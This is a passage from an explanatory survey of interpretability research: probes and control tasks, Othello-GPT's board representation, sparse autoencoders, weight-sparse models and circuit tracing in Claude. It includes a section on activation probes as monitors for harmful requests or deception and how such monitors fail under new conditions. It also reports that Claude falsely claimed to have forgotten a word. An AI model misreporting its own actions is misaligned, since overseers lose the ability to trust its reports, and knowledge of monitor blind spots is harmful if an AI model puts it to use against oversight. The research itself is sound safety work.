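Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "love" might have tag 17 in every sentence. A probe can predict such tags only by memorising them. They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. These are their results for ELMo, an early language model:

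| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on parts of speech, but the nonlinear one can memorise nearly as well as it can tag, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers, since a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second.

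*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags used in control tasks are unlike language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control tag never changes, so the best model for the control task just memorises each word's tag. Researchers can partly address this objection by designing a control to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still beat the controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen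 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

Another remedy counts the effort a probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagined sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. With a trained probe, this takes

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

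bits, where yᵢ is the correct label for example i. A label costs one bit if the probe gave it a probability of 1/2, and almost nothing if the probability was 0.99. The sender must also pay for the probe. In one version, the two sides retrain it on the labels sent so far before sending the next batch, so a rule that takes many examples to learn costs more. On one layer of ELMo, a large probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, but the parts of speech took 96 kilobits to send and the random tags 515. Unlike selectivity, this measure barely depended on the size of the probe.

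### Removing the information

A network may contain information that is easy to extract and never use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting the information. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. For a single direction w of length 1, the removal is

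x ← x − (w · x)w

They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Removing any directions may do damage, so for comparison they also removed the same number of directions chosen at random. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
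| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence that BERT uses this information, because removing random dimensions did little harm. A probe could detect the start of a phrase far better than guessing (59%), yet removing that information did no harm. The first row is weak evidence because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and removing 738 of them at random did nearly as much harm.

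Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy for a property and the effect of removing that property, though they compared only six properties. In these tests, BERT's input also included the word it was predicting. When they hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so BERT may make slight use of that information in this case.

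### A model that had seen only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a single move can change many squares, finding the current colour of each square from a list of moves requires working out which discs each move changed.

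In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, and the model received no information about the board, the colours or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the model had not simply memorised games, they trained a second one without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

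They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Someone who always guessed "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error at any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Random weights preserve some information about the moves, so probes on the untrained network beat guessing. Training the network reduced the linear probe's error by only six percentage points. But it reduced the nonlinear probe's error from 25.4% to 1.7%, so that probe must have relied on what the network had learned. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in a nonlinear form.

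To test whether the model uses this representation, they edited it. They chose a square, such as one with a white disc, and changed the activations until the probe classified it as black:

x′ ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. The researchers repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers otherwise restored some of the original board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach.

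An edit can also change a model's output through a direction the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues later showed in GPT-2. That seems unlikely here, because the edits produced nearly all the correct moves for boards the model could never have encountered.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to make a kind of saliency map. They changed each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. For the model trained on random games, the map highlighted almost exactly the discs that made the move legal. A standard saliency map could score only the earlier moves, because the board is not part of the input.

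### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty".

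A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Suppose a layer stores two numbers: m, which is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and s, which is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black whenever m and s are equal. To identify the disc's colour, a linear probe needs a value of am + bs + c that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

| m | s | Colour | Linear probe | Two ReLU neurons |
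|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black | a + b + c | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Black | −a − b + c | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | White | a − b + c | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | White | −a + b + c | −1 |

The two black rows add up to 2c, so c must be positive, but the two white rows also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can therefore separate black from white, even though the layer contains the information needed. A nonlinear probe can do so by computing ReLU(m + s) + ReLU(−m − s) − 1, which gives the last column.

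The accurate nonlinear probe of 2022 was therefore probably itself converting the model's coding into the researchers' labels. Li and colleagues were right that the model tracks the board, but they misidentified how it does so. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". A linear probe's failure rules out only a linear code for the labels the researchers chose. In hindsight "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels, since the rules are the same for both players. Chess models show the same pattern, according to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which uses board games to compare sparse autoencoders with probes.

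Labelling squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" made it much simpler to edit the model's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the direction for the desired label to the activations at each layer. Changing a disc's owner left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the earlier method.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They report that an unsupervised method matched the models' activations to the board with up to 99% accuracy, which reduces the worry that supervised probes had learned the board themselves.

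### How the model computes the board

Even a perfect probe, backed by successful edits, does not show how the model computes the board from a list of moves. Othello-GPT cannot update the board after each move, as a person would, because each update depends on the one before, and a game can last 60 moves while the model has only eight layers.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the model computes the easiest part of the board state, which squares are empty. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could split a linear probe's reading into each component's contribution. First-layer attention heads copy each earlier move to the current position, in a direction nearly opposite to "empty" for that square. A probe for whether a square is empty was 76.8% accurate before these heads and 98.9% after them. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which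 fits the "mine" and "yours" coding. The team also found directions for discs that had just changed colour, but did not fully explain how the model computes them.

From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. This did not fit the idea that the model first works out the board and then chooses a move. Edits to the board representation still worked in this half of the game, so Nanda and colleagues suggested that the model has more than one circuit for finding legal moves.

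A 2024 analysis described the model's method as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) quote one such rule from a single neuron. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The rule is often right, because a player who moves to A4 may well have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But suppose Black plays A4 to trap discs along a diagonal, while B4 and C4 are white and D4 is empty. B4 and C4 stay white, and since White moves next, they should be "mine". The neuron pushes them towards "theirs", and other neurons have to correct the mistake.

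Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They described each neuron with a decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no conditions about the board, and tested how well it predicted the neuron's activation. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then removed the neurons whose trees matched a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes a move to H3 legal. For moves outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern did.

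This is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe, but in most positions the model still gave the move a substantial probability, so it must have other ways of recognising legal moves. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Maar, which found circuits for changing discs' ownership that do not follow such rules. Researchers understand Othello-GPT much less completely than the modular addition network, even though they know every rule of the game.

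The model's board may also be less reliable than its probe scores suggest. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a study by Vafa and co-authors of a version trained on championship games. That model could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that a model can pass tests of legality and board-reading almost perfectly while relying on memorised sequences. The championship model in Li and colleagues' study was less accurate than that. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best probe misread 9.4% of squares. The version trained on random games did not have the same fault.

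### Probes as monitors

Cao and colleagues also used probes to detect broken rules. Linear probes trained on labelled examples could separate legal from illegal moves. A method that used no labels and instead measured how far the activations shifted from one move to the next reached an AUROC of only about 0.68, or 0.75 with the best sparse autoencoder they tried.

AI developers have a similar use for probes, as alarms for harmful requests or deception in deployed language models. Such a probe does not have to identify the model's mechanism, or even a direction that the model uses, as long as its predictions stay accurate. Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's work with its own models, says that checking every conversation with a second language model could double the cost. A probe adds very little because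 the main model has already computed the activations it reads.

A high score in testing does not guarantee a useful alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites one monitor whose score of 0.998 did not establish that it was identifying malicious content, and another that scored 0.94 but could make an AI agent less successful when developers acted on its warnings. Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, a monitor that catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

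Monitors can also fail when conditions change. The Gemini researchers found that probes trained on short texts did not work reliably on long ones, and they developed several techniques to reduce the problem. Model updates are another risk, because developers may keep using a probe trained on an earlier version. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) sets out to measure this risk with four monitors and 12 kinds of update. Such failures are likely when a probe relies on a coincidence in its training data. For example, the probe that predicts "outdoors" from the invented car neuron would misclassify a photo of a car showroom.

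A lower score under new conditions does not always mean that the network's representation has become worse. Garg compares each score with a floor, which is what a few simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the full input:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, a transformer had to combine the results of several scientific studies, and a probe predicted how much total weight the studies deserved. On a new kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered 0.78 of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 0.82 after it. The new data contained less of the information, and the network represented about the same share of it as before. For a developer who relies on a probe to catch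 misuse, the loss of accuracy is just as serious whether it comes from the data or the network.

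## Sparse autoencoders: replacing neurons with learned features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it without labels, then work out what each direction, or feature, stands for. To train a probe, by contrast, they must first decide what to look for, and in Othello-GPT they began with the wrong labels. Researchers adopted SAEs because they believed that superposition had spread features across neurons, a belief that Cammarata challenged in 2026.

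### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a value for every feature in the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and training adjusts wᵢ and bᵢ. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ, which has length 1, by the feature's value, and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The model's own weights stay fixed, while training adjusts the SAE to reduce the average of

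L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The coefficient λ sets how much each unit of feature activation adds to the loss. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more features than the layer has neurons could reconstruct the activations perfectly in countless meaningless ways.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and mentions of cats give them activations of 0.6 and 0.8. With λ = 0.4, an SAE could encode this in several ways:

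| Features used | Values | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each neuron | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| One for cats, in the direction (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same cat feature, set lower | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| None | – | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The sparsity penalty is smaller for a single cat feature than for two neuron features, so training tends to produce the single cat feature. But the loss is lowest when that feature is 0.8, although its true strength is 1.0. Researchers call this underestimate shrinkage. For a single feature of strength a, the best value is a − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative, where λ is the weight on the penalty. Raising λ therefore leaves fewer active features on each token, but it understates the strong ones and sets the weak ones to zero. Lowering λ makes the reconstruction more accurate but leaves more features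 active.

### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

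One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who looked only at neurons would have missed the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This was an independent check, because the SAE was trained only on the layer's activations and not on their effects on the output.

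To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the paper's authors scored 162 of them without knowing which were which. He judged examples from the whole range of activations, because many neurons look coherent only when they activate strongly. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small. The later studies that found most neurons coherent looked mainly at strong activations in much larger models.

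Replacing the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

Hoagy Cunningham and co-authors independently reached similar results in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which appeared in September 2023, shortly before Anthropic's paper. They reported that SAE features were easier to interpret than the output of comparable methods and let researchers identify more precisely what caused a given behaviour. They also hoped for "enumerative safety", a complete list of a model's features that could guarantee it would not, for example, deceive people.

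Gorton's 2024 study, which used SAEs to find InceptionV1's missing curve detectors, is useful evidence because researchers already knew which orientations lacked one.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

It was still unclear whether SAEs would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

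Almost all of one feature's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to descriptions of the bridge in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge.

That experiment confirms that the direction is related to the bridge. But the feature was set far outside its normal range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary text. The evidence is better for a feature for errors in code, because the team could both raise and lower it. It fired on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on other mistakes, such as division by zero. Raising it made Claude report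 an error in correct code, and lowering it made Claude give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. When the team raised a feature for addition, Claude said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would output 3, and explained that the function returns a sum.

Features can also represent intermediate steps. Given the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Claude should continue with "sad" rather than "happy". The two features that contributed most to this choice represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Some of the most active features were less informative, such as one for the word "be" in "want to be". A list of the most active features therefore doesn't explain the answer, so researchers need to measure each feature's effect on it.

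The team also found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because a model that can discuss lying must represent the concept, whether or not the model itself lies.

### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

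They then had a language model describe a sample of features from each SAE. To score a description, they gave a language model texts with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared scored close to chance, so the test could produce low scores.

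A random network can score well because it still passes on information about which word it received. Bricken and colleagues had earlier shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found that many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "nature", which made them very easy to describe. The researchers couldn't make much sense of the other features. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models, which suggests more abstract meanings, but not in random models.

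So a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments on Claude, because a random network doesn't produce sensible text for a feature to change.

### Splitting and absorption

The features in a dictionary depend on its size. In Claude, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues suspected that a model has some ideal set of features and that larger dictionaries come closer to it. But an SAE could keep reducing its loss by adding ever narrower features until it had, in effect, memorised its training examples, so researchers can't tell from the loss when to stop enlarging the dictionary.

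Absorption is harder to notice. David Chanin and co-authors described it in 2024 in features for a word's first letter. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" failed to fire on "short" because a separate feature for "short" encoded that information instead.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" activates both. Representing them with separate features adds 2λ to the loss. A single feature pointing halfway between them, with a value of √2, gives the same reconstruction but adds only 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower if the general "starts with S" feature does not activate on that word. Someone relying on that feature would find it accurate whenever it activated but would have no warning of the words it missed, and the same could happen with a feature for deception.

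Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B but from different random starting weights, had only about 30% of their features in common. Bricken and colleagues had found a close match for their Arabic feature even in a second model. Both results can hold if SAEs reliably find prominent features and divide up the rest arbitrarily. But when most of a dictionary depends on the SAE's random starting weights, it is difficult to claim, as Olah and colleagues did in 2020, that features are the fundamental units of a network.

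### What the dictionary leaves out

The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that the part an SAE misses matters to a model's predictions. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction changed those predictions considerably more than adding a random error of the same size.

Small errors in an SAE's reconstruction can make a large model perform much worse. OpenAI researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. The resulting model performed like one trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power, according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026).

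Larger dictionaries capture more of a model's concepts, but coverage grows slowly. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained on it, with 34 million features, had features for only about 60% of them. They found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, and estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working features. About 65% of the features in their largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. They thought that finding all of Claude's features with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

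### Simple probes often do as well

If SAEs find the units a model uses, their features should be useful for practical tasks. In 2025, several groups tested this by comparing SAEs with simpler methods. Subhash Kantamneni and co-authors compared probes built on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets, including cases with few or mislabelled examples, where they expected SAEs to help. The SAE features gave no consistent advantage. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE-based ones, and made SAE research a lower priority. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts, SAEs also did worse than simple alternatives, and the best steering method was to write an instruction in the prompt.

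Templeton and colleagues had reported the opposite for Claude, but their test was less fair to probes than those in the later studies, because they built the probes from the same few examples they had used to choose the features.

The main reply is that these comparisons begin with a concept someone has already named. *Position* (2025) urges researchers to use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, and accepts that they may be a poor choice for acting on known ones. In one of the Claude experiments, for example, the team asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and Claude claimed to have done so. A feature for inner conflict was active just before that answer. When the team increased the feature's activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for inner conflict beforehand.

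Templeton and colleagues also suggested that an SAE would have avoided the mistake over Othello-GPT, because researchers would not have had to assume that the model represents squares as "black" or "white". But when Robert Aizi tried SAEs on that model in 2024, he found only 9 of 180 board features. SAEs can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but something missing from an SAE's dictionary may still be present in the model.

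The 2026 work on SAEs largely fits this exploratory role. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) treats the dictionary as a way to explore a model's concepts. It describes interpreting a feature by finding the inputs that activate it most, or by changing the model's activations along the feature's direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) looks for a feature's function in the model's weights instead. Researchers also use transcoders, a related kind of network, to trace how features affect one another.

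### Models with mostly zero weights

SAEs describe a network's activations, but the circuits programme originally aimed to interpret its weights. Two newer approaches return to that aim, one of them by training a different kind of model from the start.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had already tried something similar. They trained models in which very few neurons could be active at once, and found that neurons still had several meanings. They explained this with an example in which one neuron is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, are each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and must guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The model therefore predicts better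 when the neuron has two meanings, even though no other neuron is active at the same time.

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

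One task was to close a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. Early neurons detect that a quotation mark has appeared and whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. People can trace the whole circuit connection by connection.

Individual weights may be interpretable too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested two weight-sparse models and reported that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights could be explained individually. This was not true of the ordinary models used for comparison.

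The OpenAI team estimates that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. The team also trained "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. If bridges work well enough, researchers could study a readable sparse model in place of one that people use, but they would have to show that the two compute their answers in the same way.

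### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights of an ordinary trained model into simpler parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed the idea because training stores everything a network can do in its weights. Its method used gradients to estimate which parts mattered on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) argued that such estimates are often poor and sometimes fail the sanity checks designed for saliency maps. Its method removed parts at random instead.

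Bushnaq and colleagues extended this to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each table of weights W as a sum of very simple tables:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads one direction, v, and writes another, u. If v is (0.6, 0.8), activations of 0.6 and 0.8 give a reading of 1, so the part adds u to the output. Activations of 0.8 and −0.6 give a reading of 0, so deleting the part would not change the output. Training adjusts the parts so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed on any one input.

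A part counts as unneeded only if removing it, alone or with any combination of other unneeded parts, leaves the output unchanged. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so they would pass a test that only removed them together, but removing either one alone changes the logit by 3. There are too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones.

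This stricter test also discourages feature splitting. If the method replaced one real part with several narrow copies, some tests would switch on many copies together and make the output too large. When the team raised the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary.

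The main decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to words like "and" and "but". One pair of parts made the model attend to recent tokens across several attention heads. Deleting one of the pair sharply reduced that attention, while deleting other parts of the same kind had little effect. Researchers had usually treated the head as the basic unit of attention, but analysing one previous-token head at a time would have described only a fraction of this mechanism.

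The decomposition is far from exact. With all the parts switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the parts judged important for each token, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached about a tenth of the way through training. The decomposition withstood a brief search for damaging combinations of parts fairly well, but after 160 search steps its output no longer resembled the original model's.

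Bushnaq and colleagues also used the parts to edit the weights by hand, and the edits changed the model's predictions of emotions as intended. As with the handmade curve detectors, an edit that works as predicted is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label. Researchers have not yet shown that such edits work in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

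## Tracing computations inside Claude

Templeton and colleagues had found millions of features at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, but a list of features doesn't show how a model gets from one to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

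### A substitute for the neurons

The team began by training a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites activations, but a transcoder imitates a computation. It takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP block in that layer and every later one:

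a_L = JumpReLU(E_L x_L)

ŷ_L = Σ_{K ≤ L} D_{K→L} a_K

Here x_L is the stream at layer L, a_L holds the values of the features that read from it, and ŷ_L is the predicted output of that layer's MLP block. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts the tables E and D to bring the predictions close to the real outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

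Letting features write to several layers gives shorter explanations. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. But if the original model strengthens the concept over several layers, the shorter explanation omits that process.

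The team then ran a replacement model, in which the transcoder replaces every MLP block. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, and the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features and fitted less closely, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model's transcoder.

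Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons because they considered neurons too polysemantic to trace. In their tests, transcoders scored better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability than neurons with weak activations set to zero. But later work on neurons, by Cammarata and by Arora, Wu and colleagues, suggests that replacing them may be less necessary than it seemed.

### A graph for one prompt

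Because the replacement disagrees with the original half the time, the team corrected it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they added an error term equal to the difference between the MLP block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also held the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the stream fixed at their values from the original model's run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the features, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the transcoder had learned nothing.

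With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is linear. The connection from a source feature s to a target feature t has strength

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w adds up every direct path from the source to the target, including paths through attention heads. The target's total, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming connections. In an invented example, a feature for saying "Austin" might receive 1.2 from a Texas feature, 0.9 from a feature for saying a capital and −0.2 from an error term, for a total of 1.9. This is the same kind of sum as the car neuron's, and most of its inputs now have names.

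The resulting attribution graph links the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error terms to the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the team pruned the graph. They converted each node's incoming connections into shares that add up to 1, ignoring their signs, and then added up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

Suppose Texas features get 80% of their input from Dallas features, and "Austin" gets 50% of its input from Texas and 10% directly from Dallas. The total influence of Dallas on "Austin" is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The team kept the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, this removed about 90% of the nodes but reduced the behaviour explained by only about 20%.

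The team then grouped the remaining features by hand. For example, when the 18-layer model abbreviated "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the letter D mattered for the abbreviation, so the team treated the three as one.

Finally, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model. They changed a group of features, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and checked whether later features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. They chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. The tests are still fairly lenient, because they kept the attention patterns fixed and usually reported the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. Some early effects also agree with the graph automatically because of how the intervention works, so changes in the model's answer are the best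 evidence.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the attribution graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital. Both lead to features for saying "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route.

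Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team inhibited "say a capital", Claude gave completions that weren't capitals.

For the strongest test, the team replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found a matching graph with features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still mentioned Dallas, a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer. The swap also suggests that the second step works for other states. In some cases where the new features did not represent a US state, changing the answer took a stronger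 intervention, perhaps because those features fitted less naturally into the circuit.

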